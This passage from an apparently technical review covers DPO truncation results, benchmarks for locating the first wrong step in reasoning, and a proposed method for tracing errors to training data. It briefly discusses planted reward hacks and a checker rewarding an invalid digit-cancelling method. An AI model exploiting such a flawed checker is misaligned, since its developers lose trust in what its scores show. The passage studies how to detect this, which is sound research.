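The second half of the responses added little or nothing on three datasets and made results worse on the fourth. Some large shifts don't show up in the totals. With 40% of the Skywork tokens, accuracy rose from 70% to 81% on reasoning but fell from 81% to 70% on ordinary chat.

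DPO gave a similar result. Training Llama-3.1-8B on full responses raised its length-adjusted win rate from 21.5% to 24.9%. Training on only the first half of the tokens raised it to 25.2%, while training on only the first quarter gave no improvement. In a separate comparison, a DPO model's predictions differed most from the reference model's in the first few tokens of a response.

These results suggest that late tokens add little information about which response people preferred, but they don't show that late tokens have no influence. DPO applies the same weight to every token's gradient, so it still trains the model on the end of a response even when the beginning is enough to identify the preferred response. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated data may improve benchmark scores while moving a model further from what people value.

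The pattern also may not hold for reasoning errors. Suppose two solutions to the ball problem share their first three lines, and only the rejected one cancels digits in line 4. The whole signal is then in the late tokens, so cutting both solutions in half leaves two identical texts with no contrast to learn from.

These results concern late tokens, not late loop steps, so they have no bearing on the slightly later influence of hard Sudoku puzzles.

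### Finding the first wrong step

Researchers have made much more progress on locating errors than on tracing them to training data. They usually look for the first error, because later steps inherit it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains that the correctness of each later step is then ill-defined, so it labels the solution up to each step instead of the step alone.

The standard starting point is ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes it as a set of solutions by various language models to problems from four mathematics datasets, with each solution labelled either with its first wrong step or as fully correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often the verifier identifies the first wrong step in a flawed solution, and how often it recognises a correct solution as correct, so a verifier that calls every solution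 correct scores zero.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with the same scoring. It has 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent, mostly open-ended olympiad-level problems. Experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. The table combines the *Hard2Verify* results with the ProcessBench results reported in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026).

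| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| GenPRM-7B | 74.3 | – |
| GPRM-14B | 75.8 | – |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | – |
| GPT-5 | – | 69.7 |

Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers fail mostly because they mark nearly every step as correct. On ProcessBench, the newest process reward model in the table beats GenPRM-7B by only 1.5 points and is well behind o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024. A developer who can afford a strong reasoning model should probably use one as the verifier.

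Failures are harder to locate in longer tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on finding the step where an agent's run went wrong. The best exact-match accuracy was 63.2% on short scientific runs and 26.8% on long software-engineering runs. On the software-engineering runs, GPT-5.5 was off by 6.9 steps on average. Combining verifiers may help. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), researchers at Amazon report that a jury of open-weight models found reasoning defects more accurately than single frontier models, at 8% to 16% of the cost.

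The first step that looks wrong may not be the one that caused the problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that an early mistake can look plausible until a later step depends on it. They therefore check whether each step follows from what came before and whether it supports what comes next. GPRM gives the verifier the rest of the solution for a similar reason. The verifier picked the wrong step in 37.6% of cases without the rest of the solution and in 15.7% with it.

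A stricter approach is to change the step and see how the result changes. *HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause of a failed solution as the earliest step whose replacement can lead to the right answer once the model rewrites the steps after it. A developer would also need to resample with the original step in place, since a model that solves a problem half the time may recover by luck. *HPFA*'s definition doesn't apply to the ball problem, where the answer is already right.

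### From the wrong line to its training data

None of these verifiers identifies the training data behind an error. Some newer RLVR methods assign "influence" or "credit" to single tokens, but they don't identify that data either. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) divides the reward for a reasoning step among its tokens according to their influence on that reward. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) weights each token by how much the model's prediction changes when it is also given the rest of the rollout and the checker's verdict. Both methods estimate which tokens in a rollout should be rewarded, not which earlier rollouts trained the model to write them.

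The closest work on training data is *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025), which scores fine-tuning examples by their influence on both correct and incorrect solutions. It measures influence on each solution as a whole, so it can't separate the wrong line from the sound ones around it. Nobody appears to have published a study that locates an error, traces it to training data and checks the result by retraining.

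The pieces could fit together as follows, though the combination is untested:

1. **Locate the error.** Collect solutions that contain the same kind of mistake, find the first wrong line in each with a strong verifier, and have a person check a sample.
2. **Build the target.** Keep the question and the lines before the error fixed. The target is the log-probability of the wrong line minus that of a correct replacement, such as "Dividing both numbers by 16 gives 1/4". Average it over many problems, so that it measures digit cancelling and not an interest in coloured balls.
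3. **Score the training data.** As when tracing a hack, score the rollouts from the rounds in which the target rose, but divide each score by line. If the target was already as high before reinforcement learning, the cause probably lies in earlier training.
4. **Retrain.** Remove the highest-scoring rollouts, with the same controls as for a planted hack. Measure both how often the model repeats the mistake on new problems and its overall accuracy.

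BehaviorTrace provides some support for the narrow target, because the planted word's own tokens gave a clear signal that the whole response did not. But scores that measure influence only one round ahead may overrate late lines, as they did late samples in the lunar-landing task.

The procedure depends heavily on finding the right line. If the verifier flags line 5 of the ball problem, the target becomes the log-probability of "The answer is 1/4" when line 4 already gives 1/4. The highest-scoring rollouts would then be those that taught the model to report its own result faithfully, and removing them would do harm.

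The retraining should also include a control that removes rollouts a language model flags as containing the same mistake. If this works as well as removing the rollouts with the highest influence scores, the developer doesn't need the scores. The scores would be more useful if the cause looked different from the error, for example if the model had learned to cancel digits by training on rollouts that correctly cancel factors in algebra.

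A planted error would make a good first test. A researcher could fine-tune a small model to occasionally cancel shared digits in fractions, then train it with RLVR on problems that include many fractions where the trick works, such as 16/64, 19/95 and 166/664. The checker would grade the final answers correctly but still reward the invalid method. The researcher could then measure how often the model uses the trick on fractions where it fails, and whether removing the rollouts with the highest influence scores makes it stop.
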